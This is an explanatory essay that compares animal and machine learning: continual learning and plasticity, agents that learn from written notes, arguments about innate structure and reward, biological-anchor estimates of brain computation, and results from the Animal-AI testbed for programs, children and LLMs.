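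A simple method called continual backpropagation largely preserved the networks' ability to learn. At each step, it resets a tiny fraction of the least-used units to random weights. For the ant, the researchers also added a slight penalty on large weights. In another test, they taught a network 100 image categories, five at a time. The standard version ended up 5 percent less accurate than a network trained from scratch on all 100, and continual backpropagation closed this gap.

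Sutton's own experiments therefore support adding to current methods over adopting a wholly different approach. They don't show how quickly a frontier language model would lose plasticity, because the team tested none. A single training run would have cost millions of dollars.

Sutton has since founded the company Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. He told Sequoia Capital that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable". The cure would combine continual backpropagation with a separate step size for each weight, which sets how far that weight moves in response to an error. In the toy network, a tiny step size for b would have protected the first answer. The network would have to learn these step sizes while learning everything else, so Javed thinks the method needs a new model trained from scratch. This is still only a plan, described by two founders to an investor, and they hope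 to carry it out in the next couple of years.

### Whether notes can replace changing weights

An AI system can keep learning even if its network stays the same. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel argues that in-context learning already works somewhat like continual learning. But what the system learns this way lasts only as long as the conversation, which *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* likens to amnesia. Stored notes are meant to preserve it for later conversations.

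An AI agent can keep learning to some extent without changing its weights. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes an agent with frozen weights that turned the feedback from each task into short written notes and looked up the relevant ones later. One model can also use another's notes, whereas a squirrel cannot pass on its memories this way. Mistral Large's success rate was about 22 percentage points higher with Claude Sonnet 5's notes than with no notes, and Claude Sonnet 5 gained about 7 points from Mistral Large's notes.

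Long jobs are harder for agents. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests agents on 120 professional jobs, each with five levels that draw on earlier work. In one job, the agent lists the fixes that an old chip design needs, and later must use that list to test the chip, repair it and warn customers. The agents' weights stayed frozen, but the agents could keep notes and reusable procedures. The best system, Claude Code running Opus 5, passed 47.7 percent of levels and completed 23.3 percent of jobs. Those figures alone are a poor measure of learning, because missing a single requirement fails a level, and failing one level ends the job. Better evidence comes from second attempts, in which agents received a hint about what had gone wrong. These raised the share of levels passed by a median of only 5.3 percentage points.

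Repeated retraining is another substitute. Cursor, which makes programming tools, collects data from many users and then updates its models' weights. Javed accepts this as continual learning but calls it inefficient, because one user's lesson competes with those of perhaps 100,000 others. Retraining would also be too slow for a robot that has to cope with a slippery floor the same day.

A program's written notes may match an animal's memory for places long before they match its ability to learn new movements. The location of a buried nut is a fact that a program can write down after seeing it once. But a squirrel gets better at leaping from a strange branch by making small adjustments to timing and force, which nobody could easily put into words. A network might make some of these adjustments by taking its own recent movements as input, but only as far as its training had prepared it to.

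### LLMs as a base for learning from experience

Patel doesn't claim that today's LLMs learn well enough. He suggests that imitating people gives a system a starting point from which it can learn by experience. The mathematics of rewards supports him. If a test reports only success or failure, and the learner succeeds with probability p, then the result carries this many bits of information on average:

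H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At p = 0.5 this is 1 bit, and at p = 0.01 it is about 0.08. An untrained network that writes proofs at random has a p of practically zero, so it learns almost nothing from its failures. Patel points out that nobody could have trained a model from scratch in this way to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Sutton and Patel both cite the history of Go programs. AlphaGo started from human games, while its successor AlphaZero learned without any and played better. Sutton concludes that human knowledge eventually holds a system back. Patel replies that AlphaGo was superhuman anyway, so a worse starting point can still be good enough. Sutton admitted to Patel that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be bad in principle. His objection is about researchers rather than networks, because he says researchers have always become too attached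 to human knowledge.

By 2026 the disagreement had narrowed. Javed told Sequoia Capital that developers can do as much pretraining as they like, and that the big disagreement is over not letting models learn afterward. Patel concedes that LLMs lack continual learning and have "abysmal sample efficiency". Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still held in November that missing learning abilities make models less productive at work, though he now expects superintelligence by 2030. The remaining question, mostly one of engineering, is whether developers can add lasting learning to the networks they have or must build new ones around it.

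### What a newborn already has

Sutton's account begins with an animal that is ready to learn, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador asks how it got that way. In *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022) argue that animals are born with most of the skills they need, or can pick them up from very little experience, because evolution has already built in much of what they would otherwise have to learn. On this view, it is misleading to compare a kitten's few weeks of practice with a network's training, because only the network starts from scratch.

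The human genome is too small for evolution to have stored those skills as a finished set of weights. It has about 3 billion letters, each with four possible values, so it holds around 750 megabytes, far too little to specify the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections one by one. In *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019), Zador called this limit the genomic bottleneck. The genome has to carry compact rules for wiring a brain instead, and he suggested that the need for compression may favor rules that work in many situations.

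Zador and colleagues, who advocate using neuroscience to improve AI (NeuroAI), argue that the circuits for sensing and moving already contain the basic ingredients of intelligence, such as flexibility and the ability to generalize from a few observations. They quote Moravec, who held that abstract thought works only because much older sensorimotor knowledge supports it. They infer that going from animal-level to human-level AI would take considerably less work than reaching animal level in the first place. To measure progress, they proposed an embodied Turing test, in which an artificial animal has to behave indistinguishably from a real one.

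Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, go further and hypothesize that a general intelligence needs a body, though it may need other things too. One of their reasons is that the only agreed examples of intelligent agents have bodies. This is weak evidence, because all those examples are also made of living cells, and few people think cells are essential. Fellous and colleagues also count a simulated body as a body, so their hypothesis doesn't rule out a neural network that learns in a simulator.

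Machines learned to prove theorems before they matched animals' sensorimotor abilities, the reverse of the order Zador and colleagues expected. A defender of NeuroAI could reply that LLMs learned from text by people who had bodies, and so acquired the results of sensorimotor knowledge secondhand. That may be true, but it would still mean that a machine can acquire abstract reasoning without first having an animal's abilities. Proving theorems doesn't test whether versatility in the physical world depends on innate structure, so this success doesn't refute that claim.

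### Whether reward is enough

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton proposed a much simpler origin for intelligence. They hypothesized that an agent trying to maximize reward in a rich enough environment will come to need perception, memory, planning, social skills and other abilities, so nobody has to design these separately. In their example, a squirrel trying to get enough food has to recognize nuts, climb to them, remember where it buried them and keep other squirrels from stealing them.

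The main objection is that the claim that reward is "enough" may be true in principle but useless in practice, because it sets no limit on how much experience the agent needs. Evolution could count as support if survival is the reward, but it took hundreds of millions of years and an enormous number of animals, and a single animal cannot repeat that process during its life. Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, gives the example of a newborn zebra, which can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes. It could not run so soon if it began by moving its muscles at random, as an untrained reinforcement learning program begins with random actions.

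### Ghosts instead of animals

Andrej Karpathy, a cofounder of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, draws a different lesson from the zebra than Zador does. He agrees that a learner needs a rich starting point, but AI developers aren't going to rerun evolution, and they have vast amounts of text from the internet. He calls pretraining on it "our crappy evolution" because it sets billions of weights to useful values before reinforcement learning begins. He likens the result to a ghost, an imperfect replica distilled from what people have written. These models might become more like animals with further training, or they might stay as different from animals as planes are from birds and still change the world.

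The analogy works best for reasoning, where pretraining makes a model competent enough to succeed sometimes, as reinforcement learning requires. It works less well for the zebra's ability to balance on four legs. Text contains very little about how to do this, so a robot would need a starting point from somewhere else, such as video or simulation.

Evolution and pretraining also supply different kinds of things. If Zador is right about the genomic bottleneck, evolution supplies compact rules for growing a brain that learns well. Pretraining fills a network with knowledge, and any skill at learning comes as a by-product. In-context learning shows that pretraining does produce some of this skill, but the experiments on forgetting and plasticity suggest that ordinary training doesn't also produce a network that can keep learning without losing what it knows or its ability to learn. Karpathy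 himself thinks animals offer several powerful ideas that developers could still adapt for LLM agents.

### What each argument predicts

An experiment could test Sutton's argument by having two copies of the same pretrained network control identical robots in an unfamiliar building for several months. One network keeps changing its weights, while the other stays frozen but can take notes. If Sutton is right, the frozen one will improve quickly and then level off, and it will fall further behind whenever something changes that its training didn't cover, such as a motor wearing out. If notes can substitute for changing weights, the two robots will perform about equally well. Returning both robots to a building they already knew would show how much each had forgotten.

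Training a blank network only from experience would test Patel's suggestion. He would expect it to lag far behind pretrained networks for a long time. Sutton could accept a slow start but would expect it to overtake them eventually.

Researchers could test Zador's argument by giving the same experience to learners that start with different built-in structure. Some have begun to do this by giving machines what a newborn chick sees. Zador should expect a general-purpose network to do worse than the animal, and a network with brain-like built-in structure to close some of the gap. Karpathy should expect pretraining to close much of it instead. Pretraining might help a machine decide where to go but not help it keep its balance, in which case it would replace only part of what evolution provides.

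If the NeuroAI claim about abstract thought is right, a network that has first learned to control a body will need fewer examples to learn abstract problems than an identical network that hasn't. *Reward is enough* is the hardest of these proposals to test, because its defenders can blame any failure on an environment that was too simple or training that was too short. To make it testable, they would have to state in advance how much experience the agent may have.

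## Comparing brains and models by size, computation and data

Running robots in an unfamiliar building for months would be slow and expensive. A much quicker way to compare an animal with a machine is to estimate how much computation the animal's brain performs and find a neural network that performs about as much. Forecasters call such an estimate a biological anchor. The idea is that a model that uses about as much computation as an animal's brain should be able to do about what the animal does. This can't be true of every program, since a supercomputer that only adds numbers would not gain an animal's abilities by adding more of them. The network also needs suitable training, and nobody knows what training would give it the abilities of a cat.

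### How much a brain computes

Neurons signal to each other with brief electrical pulses, or spikes, which arrive at connections called synapses. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated how much computation it would take to imitate this traffic. The unit is the FLOP, a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers. The main part of the estimate is:

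FLOP per second = synapses × spikes per synapse per second × FLOP per spike

The human brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses (10¹⁴ is a 1 followed by 14 zeros). Each receives only about 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, because spikes use a lot of energy. An average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. If a spike only adds a fixed amount to the next neuron's voltage, one FLOP is enough to imitate it, and Carlsmith allows up to 100 for complications. Multiplying the low figures gives 10¹³ FLOP per second, and multiplying the high ones gives 10¹⁷, 10,000 times more. Working out when each neuron should fire takes a similar amount of computation.

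Even this range may be too narrow. Beniaguev and colleagues needed a network of five to eight layers to imitate a single neuron from the cortex, and doing the same for every neuron could take about 10²¹ FLOP per second. But neurons are noisy and partly duplicate each other's work, so less than 10¹³ might be enough. Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to match a human brain, given the right software, and sees less than a 10 percent chance that it would take more than 10²¹.

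These figures aren't minimums. Carlsmith's summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), compares the method to counting the bricks in an old bridge. That many bricks would be enough for a new bridge, but a better design might use far fewer.

### LeCun's cat

LeCun's version of the comparison uses size instead of computation. In remarks that the Observer published in February 2024, he gave a house cat about 800 million neurons, with about 2,000 synapses for each:

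800 million × 2,000 = 1.6 trillion synapses

He treats a synapse as equivalent to a parameter (one of a network's weights). OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly had 1.76 trillion parameters, split across eight networks of 220 billion each. Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024) reproduces his conclusion that, since LLMs are as big as a cat's brain but not as smart as a cat, "we are missing something conceptually big" other than size.

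The conclusion depends on a synapse being worth about one parameter. Language Log objects that a synapse, together with the cells it connects, is a much more complicated system than a single number. Nobody knows how many parameters a synapse is worth. It may store less than one parameter does, since the estimates that Carlsmith collected range from a quarter of a bit to at least 4.7 bits, and a parameter commonly takes up 16 bits. But if imitating one neuron takes a network with several layers, a synapse may contribute far more to computation than a parameter does. If a synapse were worth 100 parameters, GPT-4 would be about a hundredth the size of a cat's brain, and might be too small for animal-level versatility.

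Parameter counts are a poor basis for comparison even between artificial networks. Cowley and colleagues trained a large model to predict how neurons in a macaque's visual cortex respond to pictures, then compressed it to about a thousandth of its size, according to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. If a network can shrink that much and still perform its task, its original size is a poor measure of how hard the task was.

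Counting computation supports LeCun better than counting parameters does. Given his figure of 1.6 trillion synapses and the human spike rates, Carlsmith's formula puts a cat's brain between 1.6 × 10¹¹ and 1.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. In 2020, a graphics chip that cost about $10,000 could perform up to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. So unless neurons are much more complicated than the formula assumes, a shortage of computing power probably isn't what prevents people from running an artificial cat.

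The bigger weakness is that GPT-4 learned mostly from text, whereas a cat starts with whatever evolution gave it and learns by moving around. LeCun's arithmetic is therefore some evidence against the claim that scaling up text training is enough, but it doesn't show what a network of that size would do after training that resembled a cat's life. The same reasoning would also imply that a cat's brain is missing something conceptually big, because current models prove theorems and cats don't, yet nobody concludes that.

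### A honeybee against an image classifier

A better test would give an animal and a network the same task. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) uses anchors to estimate when transformative AI (TAI), AI powerful enough to transform society, might arrive. Cotra supported the method partly by claiming that computer vision models are about as capable as bees at visual tasks and use about as much computation. Eleni Shor checked this claim in a 2021 study posted online under the username guicost. Shor was then an intern at Open Philanthropy, the funder that also published Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports.

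The task was few-shot image classification, sorting new pictures into categories after seeing only a few examples of each. Shor chose it partly because learning a category quickly is a small version of learning a new task quickly. It also seemed natural enough that a bee's brain wouldn't be very inefficient at it, unlike a human brain doing arithmetic, but artificial enough that bees probably hadn't evolved with the answers built in. Shor admits choosing it mainly because researchers had already tested both bees and networks on it.

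The bee results came from a 2004 experiment by Zhang and colleagues. A bee flew into a maze, saw a sample picture, passed through a small hole and saw four more pictures on a far wall, each with a tube. Only the tube at the matching picture led to sugar water. Over three days, each bee made about 80 rewarded visits and learned to look for the exact picture it had just seen. The researchers then put up new pictures, and the bee had to find one of the same kind as the sample. The four kinds were star-shaped flowers, round flowers, plant stems and landscapes. The bees chose correctly about 60 percent of the time, while guessing would have given 25 percent. The researchers had not trained the bees to sort by kind, but the bees did receive sugar water for correct choices during the tests and could have learned a little from that.

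To find a comparable network, Shor worked out how well the bees could see the pictures. A bee's eye has a resolution of about 100 × 100 pixels, and each picture filled about 20 × 20 of them. The closest standard test for machines, CIFAR-FS, uses pictures of 32 × 32 pixels and offers five categories instead of four. Shor estimated that the bees' 60 percent would fall to about 55 percent with five categories. Published networks scored between about 70 and 90 percent, so Shor picked the least accurate, at 72.8 percent.

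That network used about 2 × 10⁷ FLOP per picture. For the bee, Shor's calculation went as follows:

1. A bee has about a billion synapses. At 0.3 spikes per second and 10 FLOP per spike, they account for 3 × 10⁹ FLOP per second.
2. Working out when each of its million neurons should fire adds about 10¹⁰.
3. The mushroom bodies, which handle much of a bee's vision and learning, contain about a third of its neurons. A third of the total is about 4 × 10⁹ FLOP per second.
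4. If a bee takes five seconds to choose, it uses about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per picture, or 1,000 times as much as the network.

The five-second figure is little more than a guess, and if a bee chose in half a second, the gap would shrink to a factor of 100. Shor concludes that the result broadly supports biological anchors, because estimates of brain computation are uncertain by a factor of about 100. But the comparison isn't a very demanding test of the method if a thousandfold mismatch still counts as support.

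The low resolution may also make the bees look worse at learning than they are. They were right only about 60 percent of the time even when they had to find the identical picture, so their eyesight probably limited their accuracy more than their grasp of the categories did. One commenter wondered whether anyone could sort such blurry pictures reliably. Shor replied that the best networks got about 90 percent on CIFAR-FS, but those pictures have two and a half times as many pixels as the bees saw.

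The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected to the choice of task. The network's developers trained it only for few-shot classification, whereas a bee uses the same eyes and brain to detect movement, judge depth and much more, so we should expect the network to need less computation. A bee might also recognize the right picture but fly elsewhere because it wants to. Shah guessed that for a more general AI system, the advantage over brains would be a factor of about 20 rather than 1,000.

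Another commenter pointed out that the comparison leaves out training, which uses most of a network's computation. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, a larger image classifier, which uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train. By Shor's estimate, a bee's whole brain performs about 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP in a six-week life, about 200 times less than that training run. Adding the computation in the brains of all the bee's ancestors would favor the network again, so which is more efficient depends on what one counts.

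Even if the network matched bees perfectly on this task, that would show very little about its versatility. Other researchers have taught bees to tell Monets from Picassos and to recognize photographs of particular people, while the network can only sort pictures. The bees also went from matching identical pictures to matching kinds of picture without further training, a modest example of adaptation. A thousand networks that each equal a bee at one skill would cover many tasks between them, but they might not be able to adapt to new ones.

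*Estimating Brain Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition* has a similar problem. It scales up from an image classifier to the whole brain, but the visual cortex does much more than recognize still pictures, which the author realized only after collecting most of the data. One of Shor's commenters suggested a more revealing question: how much of a bee's behavior could a drone reproduce if engineers combined all the networks they have?

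### Cotra's forecast and what became of it

Cotra's own anchors were human. The aim was to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, and then when someone could afford it. For the anchors that Cotra trusted most, the formula was:

training FLOP = F × H × KP^α

F is how much computation the model performs per second, and P is its number of parameters. KP^α is the number of lessons it needs, which grows with its size (K and α are constants). H, the horizon length, is how many seconds of experience each lesson takes. For example, a squirrel that misses a branch finds out within a second, but one that buries its nuts in a bad place may not find out for four months, so that lesson takes about ten million times as long.

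Cotra set F at around 10¹⁶, ten times the central estimate for a human brain, and P at around 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly less than the brain's number of synapses. The biggest uncertainty was H, where values between a second and several years gave median estimates from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP. Other anchors were based on the size of the human genome, the computation in one human lifetime, and the computation in all animal brains throughout evolution, most of it in nematode worms. Combining the anchors gave a median date of around 2050. When Shor put the bee result into Cotra's model, the date moved to around 2035, though Shor advised readers to move their estimates only to about 2045.

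By 2026, most forecasters thought 2050 was much too late an estimate for human-level AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander argues that Cotra was right that more computation would produce much better AI, but was wrong mainly about how fast algorithms would improve. Relying mostly on a paper about image recognition, Cotra had expected better algorithms to make training about 30 percent more efficient each year. The real figure was about 200 percent. Together with smaller errors, this meant that effective computation, which counts both hardware and better algorithms, grew about 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Over six years, that compounds to a 1.5-million-fold increase instead of a 2,200-fold one. With the newer growth rates, a later version of the model puts human-level AI in 2030.

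*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that the whole method was unsound. Averaging several estimates cancels out their errors only if each estimate has some connection to the truth, and a total made up mostly of worms suggests that these estimates had none. David Schneider-Joseph found a more specific fault, which Alexander shared in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had estimated that AI was about 300 times less efficient than the brain, partly by analogy with how dialysis machines compare with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those analogies would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later, so they contained almost no information about the algorithms of 2020. Holden Karnofsky defends anchors in Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* as useful for setting rough limits on the date.

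That seems the most reasonable use for them. Any credit the forecast deserves doesn't extend to cat-like abilities, because progress since 2020 has been greatest in language, mathematics and programming. Cotra also assumed that enough training would produce the necessary abilities, which is exactly what is disputed for animal versatility.

### A child's eyes and the internet's text

LeCun thinks the problem is the kind of data, and he supports this with another calculation. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* (2024), he said that the largest LLMs trained on about 10¹³ tokens, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes at two bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he put the flow of data through the optic nerves at 20 megabytes per second:

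16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 20 million bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

By this count, the child has received more than 50 times as much data as the LLM, even though a person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read all the LLM's text. LeCun explains the figure of 20 megabytes per second in a post that Le (2025) reproduces in *Model Distillation*. Each eye has about a million nerve fibers, and he assumes each fiber carries ten bytes per second.

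The multiplication is right, but ten bytes (80 bits) per second is probably too high. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* reports measurements of 13 to 21 bits per second for cells in a guinea pig's retina, and only 2 to 3 for a rabbit's cells responding to flashing spots. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* cites an estimate that amounts to about 2 megabytes per second for both eyes. *The restless brain* gives a much lower figure of about a million bits per second leaving the retina, of which only about 10,000 reach the layer of the visual cortex where signals from the eyes arrive.

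LeCun has since changed his figures. At a Paris conference in 2026, according to The Next Web, he estimated the text on the internet and a four-year-old's visual data at about 10¹⁴ bytes each, so his figure for the child is no longer larger. The table applies each estimate to the same 16,000 hours.

| Estimate | Bytes per second | Total by age four | Compared with 10¹⁴ bytes of text |
|---|---|---|---|
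| LeCun in 2024 | 20 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 12 times as much |
| *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* | 2 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | About the same |
| *The restless brain*, leaving the retina | 125,000 | 7 × 10¹² | One fourteenth |
| *The restless brain*, reaching the cortex | 1,250 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 1/1,400 |

Even an exact figure wouldn't settle the matter, because the number of bytes in data doesn't measure how much can be learned from it. Lex Fridman raised this objection with LeCun, suggesting that language is already highly compressed. The 25-byte sentence "Glass breaks when dropped" summarizes what people have learned from many accidents, while someone who looks at a white wall for an hour receives 72 billion bytes at LeCun's 2024 rate and learns almost nothing.

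LeCun answers, in the post that Le reproduces, that networks that learn by prediction need redundancy. This is reasonable, because a network can learn to predict only what follows some pattern. Random static on a screen contains as much information as possible in the mathematical sense, since no pixel can be predicted from the others, but it has no patterns to learn. The value of data for learning depends on how many useful patterns it contains, which neither the number of bytes nor the amount of information measures.

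Counting words instead of bytes reverses the comparison. Frank (2023) estimates that LLMs receive between 1,000 and 100,000 times as much language as a child does. Children may manage with so little partly because they can connect words to what they see and do, which fits LeCun's view that language isn't enough by itself. It may also help that much of what they hear comes from conversations they take part in. Blind children also learn how the physical world works, which is a problem for any argument based on how much data the optic nerve carries. In IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, LeCun replies that they get their data through touch. If he is right, the number of bytes received through the eyes can't be what matters most.

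LeCun is more convincing about the kind of data than about the quantity. He told the Paris audience that his company's video models can already detect when something impossible happens on screen. But V-JEPA 2, the video model that learned to plan simple robot movements, was first trained on more than a million hours of video. That is over 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, and the model is still far less versatile than a cat. The reasoning that uses GPT-4's size to show that LLMs don't lack size would also imply that video models don't lack hours of video. LeCun could fairly answer that V-JEPA 2 is a much smaller network than GPT-4, and that it was trained almost entirely on video without taking any actions, whereas a kitten chooses where to look and what to push, and sees the results.

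## Animal cognition tests rebuilt as virtual worlds

The Animal-AI Environment is a simulated laboratory in which a computer program steers a small round creature around an arena and tries to reach food. The program can look around and push things, and the tests copy experiments that researchers have run on animals. Crosby, Beyret and colleagues (2020) argued in *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* that many animals can easily work out where hidden food must be or get around an unfamiliar place, while AI struggles to. They considered such tasks a natural step toward more general intelligence.

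### The arena and its hidden tests

The arena is a fenced square 40 times as wide as the creature. The program sees what the creature would see, and at each moment it can move forward or backward, turn by 6 degrees, or do both at once. Touching a green or yellow ball earns points, and the green ball also ends the test. Touching a red ball or a red patch of floor loses points and ends the test. The score also falls steadily with time. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) compares this to withholding food from a laboratory animal so that it has a reason to hurry. Experimenters can add walls, tunnels, ramps and movable blocks, and can turn out the lights.

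The testbed has 300 tests, each in three slightly different versions, for 900 in all. They form ten levels, from getting food in plain view to solving problems that require a tool. In one tool test, the food lies on red floor and the creature has to drag it out with a U-shaped block, the only block that works.

For a competition in 2019, the organizers gave developers the arena and every kind of object in it. They kept the tests secret, though developers knew that these would be problems animals can solve. Secrecy avoids the weakness in Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, which does not account for prior practice. It also helps to expose shortcuts. As *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022) explains, a neural network can do very well on problems like those in its training by relying on an irrelevant pattern, then fail when the problem changes slightly.

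### Food that rolls out of sight

One test of object permanence starts with a green ball in the middle of a patch of red floor, where the program can see it but can't safely reach it. The lights go out, and the ball rolls behind a wall on the left. To pass, the program has to look behind the wall even though it never saw the ball there.

Passing this test once doesn't prove that the program expects hidden things to go on existing. It might always turn left, or it might have learned that there is often food behind walls. Failing doesn't prove the opposite, because the program might expect the ball to be behind the wall but steer onto the red floor by mistake. Control versions can separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time:

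- If the experimenter removes the wall and leaves the lights on, the program needs much the same steering but no object permanence. Failing this version suggests that it steers badly.
- If the ball rolls behind a wall on the right instead, a habit of turning left no longer works.
- If there are three walls and the creature sees which one the ball goes behind, a program that just searches behind walls will often pick the wrong one first.

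A more troublesome shortcut is to go wherever the food was last visible. When the creature watches a ball roll behind a wall, this rule leads it to the right place even if it doesn't know that the ball still exists. A program that uses this shortcut fails the test with the red floor, because it goes to the red floor, where the ball was last visible.

### What the competition's programs could do

More than 60 entrants took part. The table shows how many tests the best program passed in some of the 28 categories, and what percentage the ten best teams passed on average.

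| Category | Best program | Average of top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Food straight ahead | 9 of 9 | 100% |
| T-maze, where the creature can't see both arms at once | 9 of 9 | 66% |
| Y-maze, where it usually can | 61 of 69 | 76% |
| Opaque and transparent cylinders | 7 of 9 | 48% |
| Radial maze, with several arms around a hub | 16 of 27 | 29% |
| Lights that go out | 52 of 90 | 44% |
| Walls and floors in new colors | 49 of 90 | 36% |
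| Waiting for a larger reward | 16 of 30 | 34% |
| Escaping from an enclosure | 9 of 18 | 27% |
| Choosing the larger amount of food | 45 of 90 | 43% |
| Food resting on other objects | 12 of 27 | 31% |
| Detours around an obstacle | 12 of 36 | 12% |
| Working out where food is by elimination | 7 of 27 | 17% |
| Object permanence | 23 of 90 | 9% |
| Tool use | 10 of 90 | 2% |

At least one program passed every test in seven categories, most of which involved little more than reaching food in an open arena. The programs did worst when they had to infer something they couldn't see, move away from food to reach it, or use a tool. Choosing the larger amount of food may look easier than it was, because a program guessing between two compartments is right half the time.

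The best scores also came from different programs, so no single program was as versatile as that column suggests. DeepFox led on tool use, ironbar on object permanence and Trrrrr on detours. Trrrrr won overall and ironbar came second. Both were customized versions of PPO, the reinforcement learning method that eventually failed in Dohare and colleagues' simulated ant. Trrrrr trained for 70 million steps in arenas that its developer designed.

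### Children and a program with a world model

These scores don't show whether the programs lacked an ability or the tests were unreasonably hard on a screen. To find out, researchers turned 40 of the tests, four from each level, into an online game for children aged 6 to 10. According to *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, the children did significantly better than 30 of the competition's programs on most tests, and better than ironbar and Trrrrr. The programs roughly matched the children at basic navigation but were much worse at detours, elimination and object permanence. Both groups did badly at tool use.

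The children's trouble with tools suggests that this level is a poor measure of animal-level versatility. Some seemingly simple tasks are hard even with real objects. For example, children don't reliably think of bending a wire into a hook until they are 8 to 10. The comparison with animals is also indirect, because animals solved physical versions of the problems rather than the on-screen ones. The researchers hoped that animals might later play using a joystick or touchscreen. Until that happens, a program's scoring below six-year-olds doesn't show that it would also score below a cat.

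Voudouris and colleagues later tried Dreamer-v3, a reinforcement learning program that learns a world model and had set records in Minecraft. They trained it for 25 million steps, including on one version of each of the 300 tests, which the competition's entrants never saw. It would still have placed 25th out of 64. A program that followed a few hand-written rules, such as heading for any food it detects, would have come 27th. That program received the identity and distance of objects directly, whereas Dreamer-v3 had to work from small, blurry images.

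The world model did help with a simpler problem, in which the creature had to press a button to make food appear. Unlike standard PPO, Dreamer-v3 learned to do this without easier practice stages. So a world model isn't enough to produce versatility, though Voudouris and colleagues think more training or a better sequence of lessons could improve the results.

### LLMs in the arena

*A Little Less Conversation, A Little More Action, Please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) gave the 40 tests the children took to three LLMs that accept images: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. None had been trained for the arena. Each model received an image and a description of the rules, and replied with a short script of commands to turn the creature by a number of degrees, move it forward or back by a number of steps, or record the model's thoughts. After the creature had carried out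 the script, the model received a new image. Each model tried every test three times.

The LLMs passed some of the tests in the first two levels, which involve food in the open and simple choices, but very few of the harder tests. They never did better than the competition's top ten programs. A group of 59 children also did better than the LLMs overall, though their results overlapped somewhat on levels where the LLMs passed almost nothing. On the first three levels, the researchers also showed the models a worked example, to match the two-minute video the children had watched. The example made no notable difference overall, though GPT-4o improved on two levels.

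These models are more than two years old, and nobody appears to have published a rerun with models from 2025 or 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to what a leading LLM could do in the arena today.

They may not even have been a good guide in 2024, because the way the LLMs controlled the creature made the tests harder. A model that turned the creature by 180 degrees got an image only at the end of the turn, so it could miss food to one side. Models often aimed the creature slightly to one side of a ball and went past it. The children and the competition's programs could correct such mistakes at every moment. The children could also learn from one test to the next, while the LLMs started each test afresh and could send at most 30 scripts. The researchers imposed these restrictions to save money.

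Difficulty with the controls could lower the LLMs' scores even where they understood the task. Someone who had to drive a car by sending written instructions, with one photograph in return for each, would probably crash however well they understood roads. The LLMs' success on the easiest tests shows that they could use the controls to some extent, but harder tests often need more precise steering as well as more understanding, so the drop in scores doesn't show which they lacked.

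Researchers can investigate this by varying the controls. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) had several language models control a range of bodies, including a simulated humanoid and a real four-legged robot, using anything from direct motor commands to more abstract instructions. If a model fails at a task with motor commands but succeeds with abstract instructions, it probably understands the task but has trouble producing the movements.

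### Inferring abilities from patterns of success

Varying the tests is another way to separate these explanations. If a program can't find food behind a wall but does well on tests with equally difficult routes and on tests that require as much memory, the most likely explanation is poor object permanence. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) turned this reasoning into a statistical method.

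They describe each test by what it demands, such as the distance to the food or how long the food stays hidden. They then assume that a program's chance of meeting a demand depends on how far its ability exceeds it:

chance = σ(ability − demand), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The chance is 50 percent when ability equals demand, and it approaches 100 percent as ability increases. For object permanence, the demand is the number of hiding places multiplied by how long the food is hidden. As an invented example, suppose a program has an ability of 6. If the food stays behind one of two walls for 2 seconds, the demand is 4 and the chance is σ(2), or about 88 percent. With three walls and 4 seconds, the demand is 12 and the chance falls to about 0.2 percent.

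The method multiplies this by the chances that the program remembers where the food went (object permanence), sees well enough and steers well enough, because the program needs all of these abilities. When nothing hides the food, the object permanence factor is 1, so the method attributes any failure to something else. A computer then infers which abilities would best explain the full record of passes and failures.

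Burden and colleagues applied a simpler version to 68 competition entries and could distinguish different kinds of mediocre program. One, Juohmaru, passed 54 percent of 69 tests and did worse as the food became smaller or farther away, which suggests limited but consistent abilities. Another, sparklemotion, passed 36 percent and showed no such pattern.

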